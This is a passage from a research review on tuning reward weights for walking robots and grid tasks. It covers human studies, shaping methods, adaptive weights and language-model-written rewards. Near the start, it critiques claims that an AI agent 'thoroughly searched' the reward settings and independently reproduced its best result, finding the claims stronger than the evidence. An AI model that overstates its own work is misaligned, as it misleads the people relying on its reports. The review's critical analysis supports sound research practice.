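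But run 33 also penalized contact force much more heavily, which alone might explain the collapse. The campaign's later tests used contact weights of −0.01 and −0.02. Run 63 appears to have used −0.01, and contact force was still its largest penalty, at about −0.4. At run 33's weight of −0.1, the same impacts would subtract about 4. With tracking weights of 5 and 2.5, a robot that tracked as well as run 63's would earn only about 6.2 for tracking. An untrained robot would track far worse and probably hit the ground harder, so its total reward could easily be negative.

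Two more runs would help separate these explanations. One would repeat run 33 with only the contact weight lowered to −0.01, and the other would repeat run 58 with run 33's tracking weights. Khandelwal and Gupta report neither. We would expect the two outcomes if the height and tilt penalties interact with the rest of the reward, but too many other settings changed between the runs to prove that they do.

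### How thorough the search was

The last two waves found nothing better than run 63, and Khandelwal and Gupta conclude that the agent "thoroughly searched" the space of settings. They list seven gait weights, four strengths of the height and tilt penalties, three pairs of tracking weights, six weights on uneven air time and two on contact force, which make 1,008 combinations even if height and tilt always share a weight. The campaign had only 73 numbered runs, and many of the earlier ones tested the simulator or HIM.

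A campaign can find a good policy without trying every combination. But changing one weight at a time around run 63 can show only that none of the changes tested improved on it, and changing two weights together might have. The paper also calls run 63 a local optimum, which is closer to the evidence, though even this assumes that the single runs were reliable.

The reward weights may not have caused many of the freezes. A chart of velocity error against each weight marks frozen runs with red crosses, next to the runs that finished, but a frozen run doesn't show what velocity error its weights would have produced. If half of all runs freeze whatever their settings, a weight that the agent tries only once has an even chance of looking like a failure. Freezes may still depend partly on the weights, since a policy that makes robots fall or thrash creates more awkward collisions for the physics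 engine to resolve.

Posture penalties helped up to −10 and did harm at −12, but the text describes −12 only as "destructive", without specifying whether the robots tracked badly or the simulation froze. A tuner would need to rerun the test before treating −12 as a limit for this robot or any other.

### Repeated runs and inconsistent numbers

Khandelwal and Gupta say the agent independently reproduced the best result five times on three graphics cards. They name only three runs, numbers 63, 64 and 72, and one of those is the original. All three had a velocity error of 0.263, and runs 63 and 72 also had the same total reward, 153.4. In the previous wave, run 59 had matched run 52's error of 0.271.

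Runs whose results match to the last printed digit may have used the same random seed. According to Isaac Lab's documentation page *Reproducibility and Determinism*, the simulator gives identical results for rigid robots when the seed, hardware and software version are the same. The standard training scripts take the seed from a configuration file unless the user gives another one. The workstation's four graphics cards were the same model, so a run on a different card could have repeated the same calculation.

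The paper reports no seeds, so it is unclear whether these repeats were independent. If they shared a seed, they show that the software is repeatable, which helps in finding bugs, but not whether the weights would work as well with other seeds.

Without several seeds per setting, we also can't tell whether the difference between 0.266 and 0.263 comes from the weight or from luck. Readings can change a lot within a few iterations. In Jahany's log, the velocity error fell from 0.54 to 0.39 and the total reward from 48.70 to 43.45 between iterations 1,500 and 1,510. That run had 1,024 robots and most of them were still falling, so its readings were probably much noisier than DHAV1's. Testing the final settings on at least five seeds, as NVIDIA advises, would have helped separate the effect of the weight from luck.

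The figures for the 7/3.5 tracking weights don't agree either. In the list of runs, run 43, with weights of 7/3.5, has an error of 0.27, lower than the 0.29 of run 39, with weights of 5/2.5. But in the passage on normalisation, Khandelwal and Gupta give about 0.32 for 7/3.5 and about 0.29 for 5/2.5. They may have written that passage before the longer runs finished. The paper doesn't make clear whether raising the tracking weights from 5/2.5 to 7/3.5 improved tracking, worsened it or made no difference once training length is taken into account.

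### What the agent's metrics left out

Khandelwal and Gupta report no test on a physical robot and no assessment of the gait. They acknowledge that some of their evidence comes from training logs rather than standardised test episodes. Velocity error and survival show that the simulated robot usually kept going at roughly the commanded speed, but not whether it dragged a foot, stamped, or sent commands that would wear out real motors.

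This matters most for the gait weight. The agent added the diagonal gait term in the seventh wave to get a more regular trot, then lowered its weight from 1.0 to 0.5 because velocity error seemed to improve. As they point out, a weaker gait term gives training more freedom to reduce tracking error. But it also lets the robot move more irregularly, which none of the numbers used to compare the runs would have shown.

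Jahany's ZHAW Wild describes a gait that such numbers can fail to reveal. At one stage of training, the robot moved forward by hopping, with all four feet leaving the ground and landing together. It earned the velocity reward and didn't touch the ground with its body. Jahany attributes the hopping to a reward that measured only the body's forward motion, so hopping at 0.5 m/s scored the same as walking at that speed. The vertical-velocity penalty, weighted at −2.0, did not prevent the hopping.

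An earlier robot with two joints per leg learned to crawl on its shins after 15 hours of training. The gait reward checked only that the legs alternated, so crawling satisfied it. Jahany therefore recommends testing each reward term against a bad behaviour before starting a long run. A tuner can do this test on paper. If a crawling robot would earn the full reward from the gait term, the term needs changing.

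### Logs kept by people

Published records of people tuning rewards by hand are much less detailed. Jahany gives a detailed log of one training run and describes the faults in two robots, but doesn't list the successive weights and their results. The remaining examples include changes but no measurements of their effects.

osrbot's *Changelog Highlights* (2026) comes closest to a campaign. It dates seven versions of a two-legged robot's training code between 16 and 24 April 2026, three of them prompted by faults visible in the robot's motion. The two versions of 18 April dealt with circling and limping. A day later the developers responded to tiny steps and weak knee lift by enlarging the reference motion that the policy corrects, rewarding alternation and knee bending more, and making the air-time reward easier to earn. The changelog gives no velocity errors or survival rates, and it doesn't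 mention whether AI tools helped.

On 24 April the same project's developers listed several faults in the learning algorithm's settings. The initial spread of the policy's actions had been too large, which caused short episodes. Training had stopped after 500 iterations on flat ground, and they raised the limit to 30,000. They also lengthened each robot's practice between updates from 24 time steps to 2,048, because 24 steps lasted 0.48 seconds, less than the 0.72 seconds of one full stride.

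If these settings were at fault, the developers had been judging their reward changes on badly trained policies. Some of the tiny footsteps and weak leg lifts may have come from too little training, as in Miller's experience with algorithm settings. The developers' explanation for the 24 steps is doubtful, since Rudin and colleagues' robots learned to trot with the same number. The developers also changed several settings at once, and the changelog doesn't show the effect of each.

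A commit history hosted by Unity, the maker of the game engine, is a more informal record by a developer training a simulated walker. Over several changes, the developer adds a reward called "hh", tries different joint strengths, removes a reward term, and investigates why the walker has started to shuffle. A later note reads "fixed shuffle step regr with 20k no hh". This suggests that the walker stopped shuffling with a strength setting of 20,000 and without the extra reward, but it's unclear from the note which of the two mattered.

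## Experts observed while they design a reward

Changelogs list weight changes but seldom the designer's reasoning. To study that reasoning directly, Booth and colleagues had 30 people with training in reinforcement learning each spend an hour designing a reward. The participants thought aloud as they worked, and an experimenter took notes. The researchers also surveyed 24 practitioners.

The experts designed the reward for a small grid game, not a robot. The game is simple enough that a computer can find the best policy under any reward a participant writes. The researchers could therefore check whether each reward described the task correctly, which nobody can do for a walking robot.

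### The task and its four numbers

In the game, Hungry Thirsty, the policy moves a simulated character, the agent, around a square grid. Food is in one corner and water in another, and walls block some of the paths. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks.

The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only when it is on the food square and not thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. The best policy is to drink, walk to the food, eat until thirsty and walk back to the water.

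Hunger and thirst give four possible states, and a reward assigns a number to each. The table shows four examples. The plain task reward gives 1 for every step without hunger. Satinder Singh and colleagues, who devised the game, found that the second reward performed best in a version without a time limit. P25 and P23 are participants.

| State | Plain task reward | Singh and colleagues' best | P25 | P23 |
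|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1 | 1.0 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The participants, from four US research universities, were 17 doctoral students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher. To qualify, they had to have done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth.

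Each participant chose a reward, a learning algorithm and the algorithm's settings, trained at least three agents, and submitted one combination at the end. Everyone received $40, and the ten people whose agents performed best received another $10. The first 12 participants struggled on a six-by-six grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four grid.

### What the participants submitted

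The participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and only two used just one. All but one added shaping, which means rewarding or penalising the agent for something other than the goal, such as having quenched its thirst. This was unnecessary because every available algorithm could learn from the plain task reward. When Booth and colleagues later tested 107 rewards that participants had written, the plain task reward performed best for two of the four algorithms.

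Shaping was still a reasonable choice. The bonus depended on cumulative performance, which favours agents that learn early, and shaped rewards help many algorithms learn this game faster. The participants may also have brought the habit from harder tasks, where an untrained policy learns almost nothing from a plain success signal.

The researchers checked each submitted reward by computing the best policy under it, using the participant's own discount factor, and comparing that policy with the best one under the plain reward. They counted the reward as valid if both policies kept the agent fed equally well. They repeated the check for different positions of the food and water, because the game places them at random for every training run.

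Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) were valid when they were in opposite corners. Ten of the 18 people who used the small grid passed the opposite-corner test, compared with four of the 12 who used the large one.

Some participants probably missed the problem by chance. Of the 12 possible layouts, eight put food and water in adjacent corners and four put them in opposite corners, which is the hard case. Each training run therefore had a one-in-three chance of showing the hard case, and someone who trained only three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing it. Booth and colleagues take such failures as a reason to treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as an exact statement of it.

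### Why P25's agent never leaves the water

Under P25's reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely. A rough calculation shows why. On the small grid, opposite corners are nine steps apart. If the agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty, an average round trip earns the following:

- The walk to the food takes nine steps at 0.3 each, or 2.7.
- Eating earns 1.0 a step for nine steps on average, then −0.35 when thirst strikes, or 8.65.
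- The walk back, hungry and thirsty, takes nine steps at −1.0 each, or −9.
- The drink at the end earns 0.3.

A successful trip earns a total of 2.65 over 29 steps, or about 0.09 a step. An agent that stays at the water earns more, at 0.3 a step, or 0.17 if it still has a one-in-ten chance of getting thirsty at each step while it drinks. Only 39% of trips succeed (0.9⁹), because the agent often gets thirsty on the way and has to turn back.

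The next table includes the failed trips and repeats the calculation for adjacent corners, which are three steps apart, and for P23's reward. All figures are undiscounted long-run averages per step.

| Reward and behaviour | Corners nine steps apart | Corners three steps apart |
|---|---|---|
| P25, trips to the food | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| P25, staying at the water | 0.17 to 0.30 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| P23, trips to the food | 0.39 | 0.62 |
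| P23, staying at the water | 0.45 to 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.50 |

For P23's reward, the estimate agrees with the exact computation by Booth and colleagues, who found the reward valid for adjacent corners and invalid for opposite ones. The agent stays at the water for the same reason that a robot stands still at a slow speed command, because moving would lose it more reward than it would gain.

Every episode lasts 200 steps, so only the gaps between the four numbers affect which policy is best, not whether the numbers are negative. P25's reward places "hungry, not thirsty" 65% of the way from the worst state to the best, and P23's places it 52% of the way. By the same estimate, staying at the water becomes the best policy once that share passes about 40% when the food and water are in opposite corners, and about 70% when they are in adjacent corners. Both shares fall between these limits, so a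 designer who saw only adjacent corners would have had no reason to doubt either reward.

### Ranking states instead of adding up rewards

Booth and colleagues wrote a short summary of every statement in the session transcripts, then grouped the 990 summaries into broader and broader themes until they had ten. In 83% of the sessions, the participant ranked the four states by how good each was and turned the ranking into numbers.

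P25 ranked the agent's four possible states, giving the highest number to being fed and not thirsty and the lowest to being hungry and thirsty. In between, P25 ranked being hungry but not thirsty above being fed but thirsty. This order seems sensible because the agent can't eat while thirsty, but the task metric counts only hunger, so P25 had ranked a step towards the goal above a state that meets part of it. The ranking also didn't set the size of the gaps between the numbers, which determine whether the agent ever leaves the water.

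Only 30% of participants mentioned rewards accumulating over time or how often the agent would visit each state. P5 noticed that a heavy penalty for being hungry and thirsty would also apply while the agent walked back to the water. P23 warned against rewarding the agent for being hungry but not thirsty, because it would collect that reward at the water instead of looking for food. P23's submitted reward nevertheless gives 0.5 for that state, so knowing the principle was apparently not enough to choose a safe value.

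Booth and colleagues conclude that ignoring accumulation was the main cause of invalid rewards. The transcripts make this plausible, but the counts don't establish it. Twenty-five people ranked states and only 16 submitted invalid rewards, so at least nine rankers submitted valid ones. The paper doesn't compare failure rates between people who considered accumulation and people who didn't, which would be stronger evidence.

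Participants also differed in how they reached their decisions. Some relied on folklore; P25, for example, had "heard that reward scaling is pretty important". Others reasoned from the task, followed intuition, tested a hypothesis or picked numbers roughly at random. Most switched between approaches. P28 set three of the four numbers by comparing states and gave the last "some arbitrary small value". At least once, about half of the participants named a specific error before changing their reward.

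### Dropping a reward that worked

Participants often kept editing after they had written a valid reward. To see whether the edits helped, Booth and colleagues trained agents on every reward a participant had tried, using three standard algorithms (PPO, DDQN and A2C). Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least for adjacent corners, 15 (68%) had dropped a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one algorithm.

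P20 was one of the 15. During training with DDQN, the agent was fed for an average of about 28 steps per episode under an earlier reward P20 designed, and about 0.2 steps under the reward P20 submitted.

The 68% probably overstates how often the participants chose badly. If someone tried four rewards, the researchers compared the three discarded ones with the chosen one under three algorithms, which gave nine chances to find a better reward. If each comparison had a 12% chance of favouring the discarded reward, and the comparisons were independent, 68% of people would have at least one such result. "Clearly better" also meant a gap of only four fed steps per 200-step episode. Participants also had little time to test a reward with several algorithms, since Booth and colleagues needed between three and 11 minutes to train each agent in their own experiments.

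Their computational experiments are better evidence of overfitting, their term for when a reward suits one learning set-up and fails in another. They trained agents with a simple method, Q-learning, on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well fed the agents stayed. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. The agreement between rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. One reward that worked well with DDQN left agents trained with A2C hungry almost all the time.

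Anyone who changes the discount factor or the size of PPO's updates after settling the reward weights may have to tune the weights again.

### A score for agreement with a person's preferences

The participants in that study could only identify a bad reward by training an agent on it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* tests a possible remedy, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward's ranking of recorded behaviour matches a person's ranking of the same recordings.

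The paper gives the example of a self-driving car. Suppose the return is 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an average return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked than accept a 10% chance of crashing.

The four options form six pairs. The reward and the person agree on five of them and disagree on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The general formula also handles ties:

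$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ the number tied only in the person's. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Rescaling all the weights together doesn't change it. Calculating it requires recordings and a person's ranking of them, but no training.

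*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* tested the score on 11 practitioners, also with Hungry Thirsty. They chose which of two ready-made rewards better matched an expert's ranking of 12 recorded episodes, rather than writing rewards themselves. Each person made four choices under each of three conditions. They saw only the rewards in the first, also the score for each reward in the second, and the score and a plot comparing the two rankings in the third.

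| Condition | Better reward chosen | Average time | Reported workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 661 seconds | 3.19 |
| With the score | 93% | 334 seconds | 1.96 |
| With the score and a plot | 95% | 393 seconds | 1.83 |

The differences in choice and workload were statistically significant, but the difference in time was not after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The times also leave out the work of ranking the recordings, which a real expert would have to do first.

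The gain in correct choices partly follows from the study's design. The "expert" ranking came from the task metric, which the researchers also used to judge the choices. The score therefore pointed towards the right answer, and the participants mostly followed it. The score would be less reliable with a real expert, who may be inconsistent or overlook something in a video.

The 65% without the score is in some ways the more interesting result, because practitioners who had only the four numbers often missed a feature that distinguished the two rewards in 11 of the 12 pairs. In each of those pairs, the worse reward gave a positive value for being hungry but not thirsty, as P25's and P23's rewards did, and the better one gave zero or less. Agents trained on the worse reward ate on fewer than two of the 200 steps on average, while agents trained on the better one ate on about 30 to 52.

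These pairs also complicate the point about minus signs. One of the poor rewards, used in four of the pairs, has the values −0.05, 0.2, 1 and 1, in the row order of the first table. Its value for "hungry, not thirsty" is only 24% of the way from the lowest value to the highest, so by the estimate above its best policy is to go and eat, but the trained agents almost never did so.

This is probably because these simple algorithms estimate how good each action is. If the estimates start at zero, actions that earn a small positive reward at the water soon look better than any the agent hasn't tried. With negative rewards, the untried actions look better, so the agent explores. The signs can therefore affect whether training finds the best policy, even though they don't change which policy is best.

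### Tuning eight weights without training

In a 2026 follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, practitioners set the reward weights for the game Lunar Lander themselves. Its reward has eight weighted terms, as many as the A1's. All 11 participants had a master's degree or a doctorate and used reinforcement learning in their work. Each saw 15 pairs of landing videos, with the clip an expert preferred marked in each pair, and adjusted the weights to match those preferences.

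After every change, the participants saw the return that their weights gave to each clip. Six also saw the alignment score. Nobody trained a policy during the session, because training takes too long for an interactive study. The researchers afterwards trained agents on each final reward with five random seeds and counted how often the agents touched down on the pad. The table lists the participants in order of their final alignment score.

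| Final score | Saw the score while tuning | Weight adjustments | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | no | 79 | 0% |
| 0.41 | no | 54 | 0% |
| 0.42 | yes | 16 | 0% |
| 0.61 | no | 21 | 0% |
| 0.62 | yes | 5 | 100% |
| 0.64 | no | 86 | 99% |
| 0.68 | no | 8 | 0% |
| 0.73 | yes | 55 | 17% |
| 0.75 | yes | 19 | 60% |
| 0.76 | yes | 80 | 100% |
| 0.81 | yes | 89 | 99% |

On average, the agents landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group that saw the score and 20% in the group that didn't, where one person accounted for all the landings. The difference was statistically significant on a one-sided test, but the groups had only five and six people, so one different result could have changed that. The group that saw the score also reported about 30% less mental workload, though they made nearly as many adjustments (44 on average, compared with 50).

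The three lowest-scoring rewards each had a basic error. Two participants had given the distance term the wrong sign, which rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad, and the third had rewarded it for crashing. The score seems good at detecting such errors. It did not help distinguish the four rewards that scored from 0.61 to 0.68, as two of them led to almost perfect landings and the other two to none.

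Effort didn't predict success either. One participant got a perfect reward in five adjustments, and another made 79 without getting a landing. Among the successful rewards, the weight on approaching the pad ranged from −1 to −2,000 and the bonus for a safe landing from 10 to 10,000. Some of that spread comes from differences in overall scale, but the ratios between the weights also varied widely.

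### Which findings carry over to robots

None of these studies observed anyone tuning a walking robot. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), He and Dragan came closer by recruiting 14 robotics experts, who designed rewards for simplified self-driving over four rounds. Because no correct reward existed for the driving style each expert preferred, the researchers checked the results for seven kinds of violation, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. Someone tuning a robot can make a similar list, but it covers only the faults that somebody thought of beforehand.

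The lack of a metric is probably the biggest reason to expect more errors with robots. Everyone in the Hungry Thirsty study could count fed steps, yet 16 of 30 wrote a reward that failed in some layouts. A tuner who wants a steady gait has no such count. People can also disagree about what they see. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters watching rollouts agreed more about whether the policy had completed the task than about whether it moved naturally.

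A robot reward also has more numbers to set, eight for the A1 and 18 or 19 for the G1, compared with four in Hungry Thirsty. The Lunar Lander results suggest that even eight are hard to set by reasoning alone, since five of the 11 rewards never produced a landing on the pad. But robot tuners train a policy after each change, so a tuner who had rewarded the lander for flying away from the pad would have seen it do so.

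Other differences make the robot tuner's job easier. Most robot projects start from a reward that already works on a similar machine, whereas the participants in Hungry Thirsty and Lunar Lander chose every number. A tuner can take days or weeks instead of an hour. Simulators also train thousands of robots on different terrain and commands in a single run, which covers conditions that a Hungry Thirsty participant might never have encountered. The tuner still has to check these conditions separately, because a velocity error averaged over all the robots may barely change if a policy fails only on the slowest commands.

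Ranking states by how good they look may cause fewer problems in walking than in the grid game Hungry Thirsty. A robot that is walking well now is usually in a good position to walk well a moment later, so rewarding good motion at each step is a reasonable way to get good motion overall. In the grid game, the best state leads to the worst one, because an agent that goes to the food eventually gets thirsty and has to walk back to the water hungry and thirsty.

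Handling objects is often more like the grid game. Suppose a robot arm earns 0.5 a step for keeping its gripper beside a cube and 1 a step for holding the cube up, but a fumbled attempt knocks the cube out of reach and the arm earns nothing from then on. Attempting a lift then earns more than hovering only if it succeeds more than half the time, and a policy that is still learning seldom succeeds that often. A designer who compared only the states would miss this problem, because the rewards rank the three outcomes correctly.

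Booth and colleagues call their participants experts, but 29 of the 30 were students, and some qualified by passing a course. Someone who has tuned walking robots for years would probably make fewer basic errors. The Lunar Lander participants were more senior, though, and four of the five who worked without the score still wrote rewards that never produced a landing on the pad. In both studies the participants were new to the task, which is rarely true of an engineer on a second or third robot. The failure rates of 53% and 80% are therefore poor estimates for robotics, but anyone who sets weights by hand could make the same mistakes, such as giving too much reward for a halfway state or judging a reward by one easy layout.

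## Controlled experiments on hand-written rewards and on judging behaviour by eye

One way to test a hand-tuned reward is to train the same robot another way and compare the results on a measure that doesn't depend on either set of weights. Several research groups have done roughly this, and the hand-tuned weights usually performed equally well or worse. But each group was testing a method it had developed or adapted, so it matters who wrote the hand-tuned reward and how much effort they put into it.

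### Potential-based shaping on a humanoid

Potential-based shaping adds a term to the reward without changing which policy is best. The designer writes a function $\Phi$, called the potential, that scores how good a state is. An ordinary term would pay the robot that score at every step. Potential-based shaping pays only the change in the score:

$$P(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

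Suppose $\Phi$ is close to 1 when a humanoid's torso is upright and lower when it tilts. Ignoring $\gamma$, a robot that straightens up and raises $\Phi$ from 0.6 to 0.9 gets a reward of 0.3, loses 0.3 if it tilts back, and gets nothing more for staying upright. An ordinary reward term would give it 0.9 for every upright step, which could outweigh the reward for following the speed command if the term's weight were large enough.

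Over a long episode the gains and losses cancel, and the discounted total comes to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so the extra term can't change which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999.

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared hand-written reward terms in ordinary and potential-based form on a simulated running robot, the MIT Humanoid. They first tuned eight baseline terms, for velocity tracking, effort, smoothness and safety, until the robot ran reasonably well, and froze those weights. They then added three terms, for an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres and a symmetrical leg posture, once as ordinary rewards and once as potentials, and tuned each version. They trained the baseline and both extended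 versions ten times each and compared them on the baseline terms alone, so that the added terms couldn't inflate the totals.

The three versions ended with similar totals. The potential version did slightly better and was more consistent. Its variance between runs was 0.95, compared with 1.91 for the ordinary terms and 2.03 for the baseline alone. The baseline policies tended to run with their legs turned inward, and adding either set of terms corrected this.

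Jeon and colleagues found a bigger difference when they varied the weight of one added term at a time, from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. Raising the weight of an ordinary term made the policy neglect the baseline terms. The upright-torso term did the most damage, because a running robot's torso naturally leans and sways. The potential versions gave much more consistent results across the whole range.

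A detail of the experiment probably explains much of this tolerance. Training was unstable with the discount factor in the shaping formula, so they replaced it with 1 there and kept 0.99 for the return. The gains and losses then no longer cancel exactly:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

The last part is an ordinary reward for being in a good state, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, or 0.01. A shaping weight of 1.0 therefore affects the best policy about as much as an ordinary weight of 0.01. Even at ten times the tuned value, the equivalent weight is 0.1, compared with 10 for velocity tracking, so the sweep never reached weights that could compete with the task.

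This tolerance comes with less control. The requested height was 0.6 metres, and the robot ran at an average of 0.596 metres with the ordinary height term and 0.639 metres with the potential version. The potential version may suit a tuner who only wants to help the robot learn, but not one who needs a particular height. Potential-based shaping also can't replace the torque and smoothness penalties, because they are meant to change which policy is best. The experiment made three of the eleven weights easier to set and left the other eight to hand-tuning.

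### Weights that adjust themselves

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, let the weights change during training. Their method, ROGER, gives the task reward most of the weight while the robot is far from its safety limits and shifts weight to the penalties as it gets closer. The designer sets a limit $\tau_i$ for each penalty, such as 0.2 radians of body roll. If $p_i$ is the current estimate of penalty $i$, then

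$$\Delta = \min\Big(\sum_j (p_j/\tau_j)^2,\ 1\Big), \qquad w_0 = 1-\Delta, \qquad w_i = \Delta\,\frac{(p_i/\tau_i)^2}{\sum_j (p_j/\tau_j)^2}$$

where $w_0$ is the weight on the task reward and $w_i$ the weight on penalty $i$. For example, if the estimated roll is 0.1 radians and the estimated pitch 0.06, each with a limit of 0.2, the squared ratios are 0.25 and 0.09. Forward speed then gets a weight of 0.66, roll 0.25 and pitch 0.09. If either estimate reaches its limit, the weight on speed drops to zero.

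The ROGER paper compared ROGER with several other methods on a simulated Unitree B1, a 60-kilogram quadruped. The reward had only three terms: forward speed, roll and pitch. The researchers chose the fixed weights themselves with a grid search, which tries a list of values and keeps the best. CRPO, one of the other methods, ignores speed whenever a penalty exceeds a tolerance.

| Method | Final speed | Time steps beyond the tilt limit |
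|---|---|---|
| Speed reward only | about 0.6 m/s | most (estimated at 85%) |
| Fixed penalty weights | about 0.3 m/s | 3 in 25,000 |
| CRPO | about 0.3 m/s | 0 in 25,000 |
| ROGER | 0.6 m/s | 1 in 50,000 |

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong describe ROGER's speed as 50% greater than that of the fixed weights, but by their own figures it is double. In their logs, the weight on roll increases when the body tips to one side and drops when it is level, during each stride. This may explain the higher speed, because a fixed weight has to be large enough for the worst moment of the stride and is therefore larger than necessary the rest of the time.

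They also trained a physical B1 from scratch. All five trials finished without a fall, and the robot reached 0.3 m/s after about 40 minutes. It learned short steps with little foot lift, and the reward had no terms for torque, smoothness or foot clearance. The comparison therefore shows that adaptive weights can beat fixed ones on a three-term reward, but not how they would do on a typical walking reward with ten or more terms.

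In a second test, a simulated one-legged hopper went 20% farther with ROGER than with the default weights from Gymnasium, a standard collection of test environments. It also used 57% less torque and leaned 59% less. The default reward encourages speed and staying upright and penalizes control effort, but it has no term for leaning, so the reduction in leaning is not surprising. ROGER didn't rule out falls.

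With ROGER, the designer still has to choose the limits and the learning algorithm's settings, and too high a learning rate led to failures on the quadruped. But a limit such as 0.2 radians has a physical meaning, which makes it easier to choose than a weight. When the researchers halved both of the hopper's limits, it still learned to hop forward, but more slowly.

### Rewards written by language models

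Other researchers have replaced the whole hand-written reward, including its terms. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 write reward code, trained a policy on each version, and gave the model training statistics so that it could revise the best one. They report that Eureka outperformed the human-written rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. GPT-4 is now out of date, but many later systems use the same loop.

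The 83% appears to include ties. It matches 24 of 29 tasks, and in the more detailed results Eureka exceeded or equalled the human rewards on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other. The human baseline was serious, because the researchers who designed the tasks wrote it. The learning algorithm's settings had also been tuned for those rewards, which favoured the human side. On the other hand, Eureka could try up to 80 rewards per search and ran five searches per task.

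Ma and colleagues also started some searches from the human reward. On every task they selected for this test, the result beat both the human reward and an ordinary Eureka search. They suggest that human designers usually know which quantities matter but are worse at turning them into a reward. This hypothesis matches the errors in the Hungry Thirsty study, where participants mostly ranked the states sensibly but then chose poor numbers.

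Lee and colleagues compared their Reward Design Agent with the hand-written rewards that come with two benchmarks, ManiSkill for robot arms and HumanoidBench for humanoids. Their system also shows frames from each rollout to a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. They gave Eureka the same computing budget and language model, GPT-5.

*Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of these comparisons that also ran on a physical robot. A four-fingered hand with touch sensors had to rotate an object while keeping it off the palm, with the palm facing up or down. Five of the six researchers had also worked on AnyRotate, the earlier project that produced the human-written reward, so they knew the baseline well and had little reason to make it look bad. They kept AnyRotate's training set-up and changed the reward.

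| Comparison | Who wrote the human reward | Machine-written rewards tried | Result with the human reward | Result with machine-written rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, 29 simulated tasks | Designers of the tasks | Up to 80 per search, five searches per task | Better on 5 tasks | Better or equal on 24 tasks |
| Lee and colleagues, 12 robot-arm tasks | Benchmark designers | 20 per search | 74% success | 90% success |
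| Lee and colleagues, 4 humanoid tasks | Benchmark designers | 40 per search | 8% success | 42% success |
| Field and colleagues, simulated hand | AnyRotate team | 100 per language model | 4.92 rotations | 5.26 to 5.48 rotations |
| Field and colleagues, physical hand | AnyRotate team | 100 per language model | 0.99 rotations | 1.18 to 1.37 rotations |

The main weakness of these comparisons is the number of attempts behind each reward. In each case the researchers compared the best of many machine-written rewards with one human reward. The AnyRotate team must have tried other versions too, but nobody reports how many. The gap might have been smaller if a tuner had also trained 100 candidates and kept the one with the most rotations. The researchers also chose the best machine-written reward using the same measure as the final comparison, or one close to it, whereas the people who wrote the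 human rewards may have cared about other things as well.

In simulation, the hand moved more slowly and cautiously with the human reward and held the object for 27.2 of a possible 30 seconds, compared with 22.9 to 24.4 seconds with the machine-written rewards. The physical hand held the object slightly longer and rotated it further with the machine-written rewards. The human reward still beat all three machine-written rewards for one combination of axis and palm direction.

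The human-written AnyRotate reward also used 66 variables and 111 lines of code, while the best machine-written rewards used 5 to 12 variables and 24 to 43 lines. This suggests that much of the AnyRotate reward was unnecessary for rotating objects, though some of its extra terms may have served purposes that the rotation count doesn't measure, such as smooth movement.

Field and colleagues also found, almost by accident, how much the relative scale of reward terms matters. The original Eureka method adds a fixed success bonus to the reward the language model writes. With this bonus, none of the 1,000 rewards from five language models worked, and the best policies rotated the object by less than a fifth of a turn. Once the models could scale the success bonus and a failure penalty to suit the rest of the reward, all five produced rewards that gave about five full rotations. Three of the models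 also needed a clearer list of the available variables.

### The tuning loop on a matched budget

These studies used different budgets, learning algorithms and language models, so their results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced a benchmark called BIRD to compare automated versions of the loop on equal terms. The researchers ran six published methods on 21 simulated tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, eight in each of five rounds, and the sixth, CARD, trained only four.

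REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, but otherwise no method consistently beat another. Gains also shrank in later rounds. The researchers think this is probably because nearly all the rewards were weighted sums, and after the first round the language model mostly adjusted the coefficients and seldom changed the structure. People who tune by hand usually do the same.

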